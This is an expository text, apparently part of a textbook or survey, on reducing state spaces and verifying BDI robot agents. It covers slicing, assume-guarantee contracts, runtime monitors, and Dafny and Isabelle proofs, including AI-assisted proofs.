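The study's tables of inputs are a good model for other reports. They list the values supplied for each percept, with a cross where there were none, so readers can easily see the restriction to thruster x. The timing rule is harder to find because it doesn't appear in the tables, the formulas or the result "no errors detected".

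A report would be easier to judge if it listed all the inputs the agent could receive next to those the checker supplied, stated when they could change, and explained each difference. Dennis and colleagues selected the inputs by hand and suggest automating this step so that nobody overlooks one.

### Slicing the program

The agent's program can also be simplified. Property-based slicing removes the parts that cannot affect the property being checked. If the property is that a red warning sends the rover to the entrance, a slicer can delete the plan that logs a failed move, because that plan prints a message and changes no beliefs.

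Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, adapted slicing to AgentSpeak programs. Their algorithm works in three stages:

1. It draws a graph of what can lead to what. Arrows run from a plan's trigger to its steps, from a step that adopts a goal to the plans for that goal, from an action to the percepts it can change, and from a percept to the plans it triggers.
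2. It marks each plan whose trigger leads, along the arrows, to something that the property mentions, such as a step that adds a particular belief.
3. It deletes all the unmarked plans.

One test of slicing used a 25-plan program for a Mars rover, translated for SPIN. One property to check was that whenever the rover places its measuring arm on a rock, it believes it is correctly positioned. The slice for this property left out four plans for sending data to Earth, which are used only after the measurement. Checking the sliced program took 25.6% less time and used 33% less memory.

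Another property required that once the rover intended to transmit the day's data, it would finish doing so. The algorithm deleted only the plan for reacting to possible new targets of the ordinary kind. With that plan in place, such a target could start a second intention at any point during the transmission. Removing the plan saved about 26% of the time and 21% of the memory. SPIN's own slicing, which is not designed for agent programs, did not reduce the state space.

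Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2009) set out the approach again in *Property-based slicing for agent verification*. Their largest reported saving seems to be a 61% cut in checking time for one property, which they achieved by slicing by hand. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher cite this figure in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*.

Winikoff and colleagues then designed a slicer for Gwendolen and tested the results in AJPF. It takes account of the order of steps and of what happens when a plan fails, and it can remove single steps as well as whole plans. In the cruise-control program, for example, it deletes a `wait` that follows the command to accelerate. They compared it with the older algorithm on two programs:

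| Program | Version | Plans | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Original | 9 | — | 12.4 s |
| | Older slicing | 3 | — | 5.1 s |
| | Newer slicing | 6 | — | 5.3 s |
| Satellite | Original | 35 | 117,554 | About 38 min |
| | Older slicing | 24 | — | No improvement |
| | Newer slicing | 24 | 67,670 | About 27 min |

For the satellite, the newer method reduced the number of states by 42% and the time by 29%. Both methods left 24 plans, so the benefit came from shortening those plans.

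The older method's slightly faster time for cruise control is misleading because, as Winikoff and colleagues found, the method deletes plans the program needs, including one that ends a goal after the agent has achieved it. A slice without such a plan can behave differently from the original program, so the result of checking the slice may not apply to the original. Bordini and colleagues had given only an outline of a correctness proof. Winikoff and colleagues left their own proof for future work and did some of the slicing by hand.

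Dennis and colleagues had reported 16,609 states and 79 minutes for the same satellite property. The version of the program that Winikoff and colleagues sliced has 35 plans, up from 21 in the earlier listing, which may explain why it had seven times as many states. Even before slicing, AJPF explored about 52 states per second, compared with 3.5 in the earlier check. Whatever changed in the software, the computer or the program between the two studies affected the speed far more than slicing did.

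### Skipping redundant orders and correcting false alarms

Partial order reduction skips the redundant orders of events that Godefroid and Wolper objected to exploring. Suppose one satellite switches a fuel line while another records its new position. Neither step affects the other, and both orders end in the same state. A standard search visits four states: the start, the state after each step alone, and the end. A reduced search follows one order and visits three. For ten independent events, the reduction cuts the 1,024 states mentioned earlier to 11.

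The reduction is valid only if the order of the events does not affect whether the property holds. If the property required the fuel line to change before the other satellite recorded its position, the checker would have to try both orders.

Counterexample-guided refinement deals with false alarms. The checker starts with a coarse over-approximation of the system. If it finds a violation, it tests whether the detailed system could follow the same run. If it could, the fault is real; otherwise, the checker adds just enough detail to exclude that run and starts again.

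For example, a coarse model of the rover's surroundings might treat orange and red radiation warnings as independent. A check that the agent never believes both at once would fail on a run that the detailed system cannot follow, because both warnings come from a single reading. The refinement therefore replaces the two independent inputs with one that can be green, orange or red. The new model is still an over-approximation, because it excludes only runs that the detailed system cannot follow. Larger systems may need many rounds of refinement, and the process may never end if the number of states is infinite.

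Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012), in *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, combined slicing with partial order reduction in a checker for GOAL and found that the combination performed in line with known results for conventional programs. AJPF inherits a form of partial order reduction from PathFinder that applies to the order in which Java threads run. None of the AJPF studies described here reports applying partial order reduction to the steps of an agent's intentions or using counterexample-guided refinement. AJPF users usually deal with a false alarm by adding an assumption by hand, which, unlike an automatic refinement, can exclude something that really happens.

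### Detecting when an assumption fails

One answer to this risk is to keep checking the assumptions while the agent is running. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, tested this with a cruise-control agent and the following property:

```
[] ( B(car, safe) -> [] ( <> B(car, safe) || B(car, braking) ) )
```

The property requires that once the car has believed conditions to be safe, at every later moment it either believes that it is braking or will eventually believe that conditions are safe again. With all 16 combinations of the four percepts, AJPF took 18 minutes 55 seconds and explored 949 states. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals left ten combinations, for which AJPF took 4 minutes 45 seconds and explored 355 states. These assumptions saved 75% of the time,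 far more than slicing saved for the satellite, but the result now depended on the driver behaving as assumed.

To show the danger, the researchers changed the program so that the driver could always override the agent. The property is false with all 16 combinations, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the agent from braking. It is true under the two assumptions, so AJPF would have passed the program. In a motorway simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. A monitor running alongside the agent logged the unsafe acceleration as it happened and reported which assumption the driver had broken.

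The monitor and the environment for AJPF are generated from the same description, so they are meant to encode the same assumptions. In the 2021 version, an engineer writes each assumption in a restricted form of English, such as "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe". A compiler turns it into an expression that defines which sequences of events are allowed. The monitor receives every belief that the environment adds or removes and every action the agent takes, and checks each one against the expression. For the expressions in that study, the time needed to check an event does not grow with the length of the run.

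If a violation occurs during testing, the developers need to revise the assumption and run AJPF again. If one occurs after deployment, Ferrando and colleagues propose handing control to a person or a failsafe system.

Mistaken assumptions are easy to write. In one example from the 2021 paper, the car must believe the driver is accelerating before it can believe it is at the speed limit. The researchers justify this by explaining that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit. But the agent can accelerate without the driver, which is the purpose of cruise control, so the assumption rules out normal operation. A monitor would expose the mistake the first time the agent reached the limit by itself.

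The same language lets an engineer state that an action causes a belief, which means the belief must be the next relevant event. Winikoff and colleagues note that, in practice, an action's effects may come later or not at all.

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a similar monitor for robots. The monitor compares the robot's inputs before and after each step, together with its outputs, and uses a logic solver to identify every assumption the step broke. Identifying the assumption matters because the right response to a driver who accelerates dangerously may be wrong for a driver who presses both pedals.

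A monitor can be wrong. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that programs usually receive their inputs through a software library, which may change the format of the data. An alarm based on the converted data might not correspond to a real violation, so they verify the monitor against the original assumption before deployment. Ferrando and colleagues had a related gap in 2018, when they had not yet shown that the environment their tool generated for AJPF matched its source description.

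Even a correct monitor reports a violation only when it occurs, which may be too late to prevent a crash. It also observes only the agent's percepts and actions, not the road. If a faulty sensor reported a safe distance when the car in front was too close, the driver could accelerate without breaking either assumption, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

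## Checking one component at a time

Abstraction keeps a state space small by leaving out detail. Another method is to check a system's components separately and then work out what the results imply about the whole system. If two components have *m* and *n* states, the system they form can have up to *m* × *n* states, because any state of one may occur with any state of the other. Checking the components separately covers only *m* + *n* states in total.

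In the satellite study, AJPF explored 1,381 states to check that the leader believes a line has formed, and 472 to check that a satellite reports holding its position. Together, the two programs could have up to 1,381 × 472 = 651,832 states, which would take more than three days to explore at the study's average rate. The separate checks took less than 22 minutes. With four satellites and a leader, the upper limit rises to about 7 × 10¹³ states, while five separate checks would explore 3,269 in total. Real systems stay well below this limit, but even if this one reached only 1.8% of it, as the three warehouse robots did of theirs, it would have more than a trillion states.

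Checking components separately has two drawbacks. Each check needs a stand-in for the missing partner, which may cause false alarms by sending messages that the real partner never would. Each result also covers only one component, but people usually want to know what the whole system will do.

### Two rescue robots

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to combine such results. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to Pnueli. For each component, the verifier states an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. The guarantee must hold whenever the assumption does. The results can be combined if the guarantees of some components imply the assumptions of others.

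Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this by giving their search robot a partner. The searcher looks for a person in the rubble and sends the location to a lifter, which clears the rubble away. In the notation of a property file, slightly simplified, the argument runs:

```
[] ( B(searcher, found) -> <> B(searcher, sent(human)) )      // checked
[] ( B(searcher, sent(human)) -> <> B(lifter, received(human)) )  // assumed
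[] ( B(lifter, received(human)) -> <> B(lifter, free(human)) )    // checked
--------------------------------------------------------------
[] ( B(searcher, found) -> <> B(lifter, free(human)) )        // conclusion
```

AJPF verified the first and third lines separately. The second line is the assumption that messages arrive, which depends on the radio link and not on either program. The conclusion follows because the outcome of each line is the starting condition of the next. An automated prover confirmed this step, so AJPF did not have to explore the combined states of the two robots.

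The third line holds only if the lifter concludes from its own work that the person is free. Dennis and colleagues also programmed a lifter that keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF cannot show that this lifter ever believes the person is free, because the sensors might never report a clear area. AJPF did show that once the lifter believes there is a person at some location, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. To derive the third line for this lifter, the researchers had to assume that whenever it forms this intention, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. The rescue could then fail because of the radio or the rubble, even if both programs were correct.

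The satellite results leave a larger gap. The leader's check assumes that every satellite it has assigned to a position will eventually report holding it. The satellite's check shows that the satellite sends this report, but only for the middle position and only if routes arrive and work. To remove the assumption, a verifier would have to repeat the satellite's check for the other positions and add an assumption about message delivery.

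### Rules for combining contracts

Luckcuck and colleagues turn this kind of argument into general rules for robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. They give each component a contract with an assumption A about its inputs and a guarantee G about its outputs. The contract means that if an input satisfies A, the component will eventually produce an output that satisfies G. There are three basic rules:

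| Arrangement | What the verifier must show | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence: 1 feeds 2, 2 feeds 3, and so on up to *n* | Each guarantee implies the next component's assumption | A₁ ⇒ ◇Gₙ |
| Branching outputs: 1 feeds each of 2 to *n* | G₁ implies every one of A₂ to Aₙ | A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂ ∧ … ∧ ◇Gₙ |
| Joined inputs: 1 to *n*−1 all feed *n* | G₁ to Gₙ₋₁ together imply Aₙ | A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ₋₁ ⇒ ◇Gₙ |

Every rule also requires each component to meet its own contract and the connected inputs and outputs to match. The rescue robots fit the sequence rule if the radio link counts as a component. Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate branching with a rover whose goal-selection component feeds two route planners, one for trips to the charger and one for other destinations.

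Joined inputs need an extra premise, because "eventually" does not specify when. If navigation eventually reports arrival and a sensor eventually reports a radiation level, the two reports might still never be available at the same moment. In logical terms, ◇p ∧ ◇q does not imply ◇(p ∧ q). Luckcuck and colleagues therefore assume that a component's outputs persist once produced, and leave it to the user to ensure this.

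A fourth rule, for loops, combines the first three. It assumes that every component in the loop finishes and produces a correct result for each input. Reasoning about loops often requires an invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass. The researchers leave finding suitable invariants to future work. They also assume throughout that no contracts depend on each other in a circle.

### Deriving a property of the rover

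For the inspection rover in the nuclear waste store, Luckcuck and colleagues reduce the ROS program to four components:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | It reports exactly one position |
| Navigation | There is exactly one reported position | It reports arrival at a point exactly when the current command is to move there and localisation places the rover there |
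| Radiation sensor | The reading is zero or more | After a command to inspect a waypoint, it marks the waypoint as inspected and classes the reading as green, orange or red |
| Agent | The radiation level is green, orange or red | It inspects each waypoint, moves on if the radiation is safe, and otherwise returns to the entrance |

The derivation applies the rule for joined inputs, since the agent receives information from navigation and the radiation sensor:

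1. The guarantees of navigation and the sensor must together imply the agent's assumption.
2. The agent assumes only that the level is one of the three colours. This is true by definition, because the contracts allow no other value.
3. Therefore, if there is exactly one reported position and the reading is zero or more, the agent's guarantee will eventually hold.

Localisation guarantees exactly one position, so the sequence rule can remove that condition and leave only the one about the reading.

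The rule for joined inputs also requires the agent's inputs to be exactly the outputs of the other two components. The agent's contract lists a fourth input, the map from coordinates to waypoints, which neither component produces. Treating the map as fixed, as the agent's program does, easily resolves this mismatch.

A more serious weakness is that the property covers little of the mission. One of the rover's requirements is that it eventually inspects every waypoint or ends the mission because of high radiation. Luckcuck and colleagues present the agent's guarantees as supporting this requirement, but the contracts do not establish it. The navigation contract guarantees that arrival is reported correctly, but not that the rover will arrive. A rover that never moved could satisfy all four contracts.

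### The loop between agent and navigation

The agent orders a move, navigation reports arrival, and the agent uses the report to choose its next order. Suppose navigation's contract guaranteed a report only if the agent sent an order, and the agent's contract guaranteed an order only if it received a report. Both components could then wait forever without violating either contract.

The rover's contracts avoid circular assumptions, even though the data flows in a circle, because navigation's contract assumes nothing about the agent's orders. This is also why navigation's contract is so weak. To guarantee arrival, it would have to assume that the agent names reachable places and does not change its order on the way. The agent's orders depend on navigation's reports, so the assumptions would then be circular.

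A verifier could still break such a circle by reasoning forward from the start of the run. The agent begins with the goal of inspecting waypoint 1, so it can send its first order without a report, and each later order depends only on earlier reports. The rules do not yet include this kind of argument.

The premise that outputs persist conflicts with the loop. Under navigation's contract, the report of arrival at waypoint 4 is true only while the current command is to move there, so it must become false once the agent orders an inspection. Yet under the agent's contract, the agent moves on only when it has both the report of arrival and the record of the inspection. The Gwendolen program avoids this problem because the report triggers a single plan that carries out the inspection and then adopts the next goal, so the report does not need to stay true.

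### Four components and four kinds of evidence

Luckcuck and colleagues then checked that each component meets its contract, using a different method for each.

**Localisation.** They reviewed the code and found that its message format allows only one position at a time. They did not test this in simulation because the simulated sensors had no noise, so the result would have meant little. The contract requires one position but not the correct one, so a component that always reported the entrance would pass.

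To test navigation, the researchers ran 47 simulations in which the rover drove to a random location. It stopped on average 21.4 cm from its target, with a best result of 8 cm and a worst of 43 cm. They had set a tolerance of 25 cm in each of the two directions and concluded that navigation met its contract. The average is within this tolerance, but the worst run is not, because a rover that is 25 cm off in both directions is only about 35 cm from its target. The reported standard deviation of 4 mm must also be a mistake, since the best and worst of the 47 runs alone imply at least 3.7 cm. The researchers may have meant 4 cm.

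They checked the agent with AJPF, but had to translate the contract by hand, and the translation changed its meaning. The contract requires an inspection at every uninspected waypoint and a return to the entrance whenever the radiation is orange or red. At an uninspected waypoint with a red warning, the agent would have to give both commands at once. The AJPF version removes the conflict by requiring an inspection only when there is no warning.

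The contract also requires the rover to return to the entrance if there is no waypoint *i* + 1, for every number *i* and not just the rover's current waypoint. Since there is no waypoint 13, the condition is always true, and the rover would always have to head for the entrance. The AJPF version applies the condition only at waypoint 12. Both changes bring the properties closer to what the researchers evidently intended, but they also mean that AJPF did not verify the contract that the rules combine.

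**Radiation sensor.** They wrote a short model of this component and proved its properties by hand in Hoare logic, which places a condition before a program and another after it. In condensed form, the property for green reads:

```
{ level < 120 }                       // before: the level is below 120
reading := level
colour := green    if reading < 120
          orange   if 120 <= reading < 250
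          red      if reading >= 250
{ colour = green }                    // after: the colour is green
```

After the first instruction, the reading is below 120, so the program chooses green. It can't choose another colour, because that would require a reading both below 120 and at least 120. The proof covers every possible reading below 120, which no set of tests could do, but it applies to the model, not the code that runs on the rover.

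### What the combined guarantee is worth

The rules treat every contract as certain, so their conclusion is no more reliable than the weakest evidence behind it. For the rover, the weakest evidence is probably that for navigation. Even if all 47 runs had ended within the tolerance, they would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6% per move at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a tour of twelve waypoints and the return to the entrance would more likely than not include a failure. Checking the agent more thoroughly would not change the 6% figure.

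A formal proof is not automatically the strongest evidence for a component. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) present an earlier version of the contract approach in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*. They point out that formal verification is usually feasible only for an abstraction, whereas testing can examine the real code, so they place more confidence in a component that has passed several kinds of check.

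Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, tried to quantify this confidence. For a rover with four components, they considered three kinds of method: testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods. They judged nine of the twelve possible pairs of component and method usable and gave the system a score of 9/12, or 75%.

This score counts methods without weighing their results. If nobody had checked the vision component, the system would still score 75% as long as the hardware interface had passed all three kinds of check. The four checks in the waste store would score 3/12, because each component had one check and one of those was code review, which is not among the three kinds. Neither number is the probability that the rover will behave correctly. Luckcuck and colleagues list confidence as future work.

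The mixture of methods has a practical justification. Localisation and navigation rely on established ROS packages, while the agent is new code that makes the high-level decisions. Using AJPF for the agent applies the most exhaustive method to the component with the least prior experience to rely on. The contracts also let engineers replace one component and check only the replacement, as long as it meets the same contract. Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate this with a second version of the agent written in another language.

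### How widely the rules apply

Luckcuck and colleagues apply the rules by hand. They consider the soundness of the rules obvious and do not publish proofs of it. They acknowledge that the link between a component's contract and the check of that component is not formal. The differences between the agent's contract and its AJPF properties show how much can change between contract and check.

More automated methods exist for ordinary program code. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents BMC-Agent, in which language models direct a bounded model checker, a tool that examines runs only up to a limited length. Each function has a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. If the checker finds a counterexample that could not occur in practice, the system refines the contracts and propagates the change to related functions. BMC-Agent has found confirmed defects in heavily tested code,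 but when it finds code correct, that result holds only up to the chosen bounds.

The waste-store rules also work forwards from the contracts, so they may not reach the property that matters most. Luckcuck and colleagues tried the rules on the rover with two route planners, which some of the team had verified with a different tool in an earlier project. The earlier verification started from the requirement that the rover never runs out of battery and showed that the component contracts imply it. The waste-store rules yielded only the related property that the rover recharges fully when it needs to.

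To find out how widely the approach might apply, the researchers examined 56 published verifications of autonomous systems. They judged that it would suit 20, though only three of these involved ROS nodes. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar parts, which the rules cannot handle. Four systems had no separate components, and the researchers considered ten cases borderline, mostly fixed-size teams of robots or devices. They based these judgments on reading the papers and did not try to verify the systems again.

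Work on language-model agents applies the same principle to concerns instead of physical components. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two projects that verify properties of memory, tool calls and human oversight separately and then combine them. Developers can then update one group of properties without rechecking the rest. The combination still covers only the concerns that someone has specified. Of seven systems the survey compares, six do not address credential handling and the seventh does so only partly.

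### Monitors as a safety net

Because the evidence for some contracts is weak, Luckcuck and colleagues also check them while the robot runs. Their tool, VANDA, translates each contract's guarantees into a monitor. The monitor observes the messages between components and passes them to a separate program, the oracle, which compares them with the guarantees. If the oracle finds a violation, the monitor publishes an error message that other components can react to.

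Monitoring avoids state-space explosion because a monitor only has to decide whether one sequence of events satisfies a property, whereas a model checker has to consider every possible sequence (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *ROSMonitoring 2.0*). The time the rover's monitors need grows in proportion to the length of the run.

However, the monitors can observe only what the components publish. The rover's agent did not publish some of its beliefs, so the researchers had to make it send them as messages. When a property involves several message channels, messages can also reach the monitor in the wrong order. In an example from Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues, an aircraft's monitor might receive the battery's status before the charge level that determined it. Their version of the monitoring software holds messages until every channel has delivered one, then releases the earliest.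 If a channel can't send anything until a held message gets through, the system may deadlock.

Ferrando and colleagues used monitors to check the assumptions behind an AJPF result, but VANDA's monitors check only guarantees. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that this is enough for most connections between components, because one component's assumption follows from another's guarantee. But it leaves assumptions about the outside world unchecked. For example, the radiation sensor's contract assumes that readings are never negative. If a faulty detector sent −1, the model of the sensor component would class it as green, and the rover would carry on. No guarantee covers this case, so the monitors would raise no alarm.

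Luckcuck and colleagues timed the rover's mission with and without the monitors, averaging over 30 runs, and found a negligible difference. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) reports a similar result for a simulated inspection rover, with an overhead that stayed almost constant as the number of waypoints increased. In both studies the monitors only observed messages, without delaying them.

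Monitors that can block a command take longer because each message has to wait for the oracle's decision. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) tested such monitors on ROS actions, the commands for longer operations such as driving to a location. In one simulation, a robot with an arm was carrying a box when it received a command to open its gripper. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box. When the monitor was running, it detected that the robot was still driving and blocked the command, so the gripper stayed closed and the drive continued. Neither the navigation software nor the arm software could have enforced this rule alone, because neither had complete information about the other.

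Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay that monitoring adds, using very short actions that only calculated a sequence of numbers. The median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 milliseconds more per action. This delay would hardly matter for a half-minute drive, but it could be a problem for a robot that performs many short actions in quick succession. The oracle in these tests approved every message without evaluating a property, so a real one could take longer.

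## Proof that does not enumerate states

The hand-written proof for the radiation sensor covered every reading below 120 without listing any of them. Deductive verification applies this kind of reasoning to whole programs, using logical rules to derive a property from the program's text instead of exploring its states. The effort depends on how hard the argument is, so a program with infinitely many states can have a short proof.

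As in the sensor's proof, the verifier states a condition P before a piece of code, the precondition, and a condition Q after it, the postcondition. The Hoare triple { P } code { Q } means that if P is true and the code runs to its end, Q is then true. When instructions run one after another, the postcondition of each serves as the precondition of the next. A loop can run any number of times, so it needs an invariant. The verifier shows that the invariant is true before the loop starts and that every pass preserves it. By induction, it is then true after any number of passes.

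### One proof for any number of waypoints

Suppose a rover has to inspect waypoints 1 to *n*. To keep the example short, assume every move succeeds and there are no radiation warnings.

```
{ n >= 0 }                           // precondition
i := 1
while i <= n do
    // invariant: i <= n + 1, and the rover has inspected
    //            waypoints 1 to i - 1
    move to waypoint i
    inspect waypoint i
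    i := i + 1
{ the rover has inspected waypoints 1 to n }     // postcondition
```

The proof has three steps:

1. Before the loop, *i* is 1. The invariant then concerns waypoints 1 to 0, of which there are none, so it is true.
2. Suppose the invariant is true at the start of a pass. The rover inspects waypoint *i*, so it has now inspected waypoints 1 to *i*. Adding 1 to *i* turns this back into "1 to *i* − 1". Since *i* was at most *n* before the addition, it is now at most *n* + 1.
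3. The loop ends only when *i* is greater than *n*. The invariant limits *i* to *n* + 1, so *i* must equal *n* + 1, and the rover has inspected waypoints 1 to *n*.

The loop ends after *n* passes because the number of waypoints left, *n* + 1 − *i*, falls by one in each pass and cannot go below zero.

The argument does not depend on *n*, so it holds for any number of waypoints. AJPF needed a separate property for each of the rover's waypoints, and its results apply only to that one route. If warnings can occur, the invariant still works. The loop may stop early, so the postcondition becomes that the rover has either inspected every waypoint or received a warning.

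Luckcuck and colleagues recall that Kind 2 could not handle grids larger than 4 by 4 in the earlier rover project. The team therefore turned to Event-B, a method based on proof, and verified the route planner's requirements for grids of any size. To do this, they had to replace the planner's engineering model with a more abstract one, which may have reduced accuracy.

Finding the invariant is usually the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every program. A statement can also be too weak to prove without additional facts. In the Gwendolen program, the loop is spread over several plans, so a proof has to show that each plan preserves the invariant. Suppose we want to prove that the agent believes `inspected(4)` only if it took a reading at waypoint 4. The plan that adds this belief takes the number from the belief `going(4)` when a move succeeds. The proof therefore also needs the fact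 that the number in `going` is the waypoint the rover has just reached.

The published plans do not guarantee this. The plans for radiation warnings add `going(0)` without erasing `going(4)`, so if a warning arrives while the rover is driving to waypoint 4, the agent holds both beliefs. When the rover reaches the entrance, the inspection plan's guard can still succeed with waypoint 4, in which case the agent takes a reading there and records waypoint 4 as inspected. The AJPF properties about inspection exclude this case because they apply only when the agent does not believe it is heading for the entrance. The listing is only part of the program, so other code may prevent the error, but anyone attempting an inductive proof would have had to check whether it does.

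### A Dafny agent for the waste store

Luckcuck and colleagues wrote their second version of the agent in Dafny, a programming language in which preconditions, postconditions and invariants are part of the code. Dafny's verifier translates a program into an intermediate language called Boogie and produces proof obligations, logical statements that together imply the program meets its contract. Z3, an automatic solver, then tries to prove each obligation, and it proved all of them for this agent.

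The agent is a single method that returns a list of commands. Its inputs are the waypoints, the current position, the radiation level and whether the software for the wheels is ready. These are the main parts of its contract, in simplified notation:

```
requires 0 <= currentpos <= 12
requires |waypoints| == 13                 // 12 waypoints and the entrance

ensures !wheelsready ==> actions == []     // wheels not ready: no commands

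ensures for every i:                       // not yet inspected: inspect it
    wheelsready && at(i) && !inspected(i)
    ==> Command(Inspect, i) in actions

ensures wheelsready && (radstat == red || radstat == orange)
    ==> Command(MoveNext, 0) in actions    // warning: go to the entrance
```

The method builds its list of commands in a loop with five invariants. One of them, in shortened form, reads:

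```
invariant time > 0 && (radstat == red || radstat == orange)
    ==> Command(MoveNext, 0) in actions
```

This invariant is almost the same as the postcondition about warnings, but it adds the condition `time > 0`, which means that the loop has completed at least one pass. Without that condition, the invariant would be false at the start, when the list is empty. When the loop ends, `time` is above zero, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

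Dafny also requires a proof that the loop ends, so the researchers added the variable `time`. It starts at 0, each pass adds 20, and the loop stops at 200. Each of the ten passes orders at most one inspection, so a single call could not order inspections of all twelve waypoints.

The published agent is less general than the method allows because it fixes the number of locations at 13, which Dafny does not require. Luckcuck and colleagues note that they could leave the number open, mainly by requiring the current position to be on the list and letting the function that picks the next waypoint depend on the list's length. A loop that planned a whole tour would also need a limit that grows with the list.

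The contract also covers less than the *n*-waypoint proof. The method never changes `at` or `inspected`, so ordering an inspection does not mark a waypoint as inspected, and no postcondition requires the rover to inspect every waypoint. After a safe inspection, the agent's original contract requires a move to the next waypoint, but the Dafny version requires only a move to some waypoint, which could be the rover's current one.

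Returning a list resolves the original contract's conflict between inspecting a waypoint and leaving because of a warning, because the Dafny agent can put both commands on its list. The contract does not specify which comes first.

Someone has to rewrite this agent by hand as a ROS node before the robot can use it. The researchers expect this to be relatively straightforward, but Z3's proof would not rule out mistakes in the rewrite. The Gwendolen agent can control the robot directly. Its checker also supports temporal logic, which suits an agent that keeps running, whereas a Dafny postcondition describes the result of a method that ends.

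### GOAL agents in Isabelle/HOL

A Dafny program has no built-in beliefs, goals or intentions. For GOAL, the agent language that Jongmans and colleagues model-checked, there is a proof method that does include beliefs and goals. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* shows that certain temporal properties of a GOAL agent follow from Hoare triples for its actions alone. In these triples, the conditions before and after an action concern the agent's beliefs and goals. The main rules are:

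```
φ unless ψ      for every action a:            { φ and not ψ } a { φ or ψ }

φ ensures ψ     the same, and
                for at least one action a:     { φ and not ψ } a { ψ }

φ leads to ψ    a chain of "ensures" steps from φ to ψ
```

"Unless" means that once φ is true, it stays true until ψ becomes true, if it ever does. If ψ is "false", φ can never stop being true, so it is an invariant if it holds at the start. "Ensures" adds that ψ will become true, assuming the agent never neglects an action forever, so the action that makes ψ true eventually runs. The number of triples grows with the number of actions and the number of steps in the argument, not with the number of states.

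*Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) formalised this method in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A person writes the proof with some automatic help, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Jensen proved that the method's rules are sound, meaning they never establish a false property, and applied them to an example.

In the example, one agent has to collect one block. It goes to a room, moves next to the block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. Each of these is a separate action. Jensen proved that an agent that starts in the drop zone with this goal eventually believes it has collected the block. The proof is a chain of five "ensures" steps. Each step needs a triple for each of the five actions, so the proof needs 25 triples.

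Only one action is possible in each situation, so the agent passes through just six mental states. A model checker would finish such an example at once. The proof took about 1,100 lines, plus about 2,400 for the general framework. Part of the work was showing that the triples describing the actions do not contradict one another, since one could prove anything from contradictory descriptions. Jensen calls the manual proofs tedious and notes that Isabelle's automation needs further work to suit them.

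The framework also leaves out most of what makes BDI programs hard to check. It covers a single agent and assumes that only the agent's own actions change its beliefs, so it cannot model a radiation warning that arrives unprompted. Its agent logic has no variables, so a rover would need a separate symbol for each waypoint, and the logic could not express the invariant for an arbitrary *n*. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) says the Isabelle work gives high confidence but can express only a subset of GOAL programs.

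The proof is further from the running code than an AJPF check is. Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (2021) describes how to translate GOAL code into the agent logic. The Isabelle work does not prove this translation correct, and the example is a much simplified version of the real program.

Jensen does not report how many hours the proofs took. An earlier paper, *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), covered the logic of beliefs and goals but not yet actions or temporal properties. Both papers came out of a doctoral project that ran from February 2019 to February 2022 and included other research, so three years is an upper limit for the GOAL work. Jensen found no earlier work that used a proof assistant to verify agents.

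### Proofs written by AI systems

Human labour has long limited this kind of verification. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, took six person-years and ran to 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler. The same paper reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 22 person-years.

AI systems have changed these figures considerably. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of kernel code. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop a new proof framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6.

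Checking this kernel state by state would be infeasible. It runs on up to eight processor cores, and the hardware model allows their individual memory accesses to interleave in any order, along with interrupts, disk operations and power failures. The proof uses concurrent separation logic, which tracks which core controls which part of memory. This allows the proof to consider one core at a time, and a general theorem extends the result to every interleaving. xv6's original developers did not design it for verification.

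*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a similar project for a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while a program runs. AI agents wrote a proof about 75 times as long as the code, and the project took 29 days. Much of the proof was long but easy, and length is less of an obstacle for an AI system than for a person. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents both write and verify security software. The prover confirmed 49,280 proof obligations, and Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than supervising comparable verification by hand. The proofs establish full correctness for selected parts of the software, but for most of it they only rule out run-time errors.

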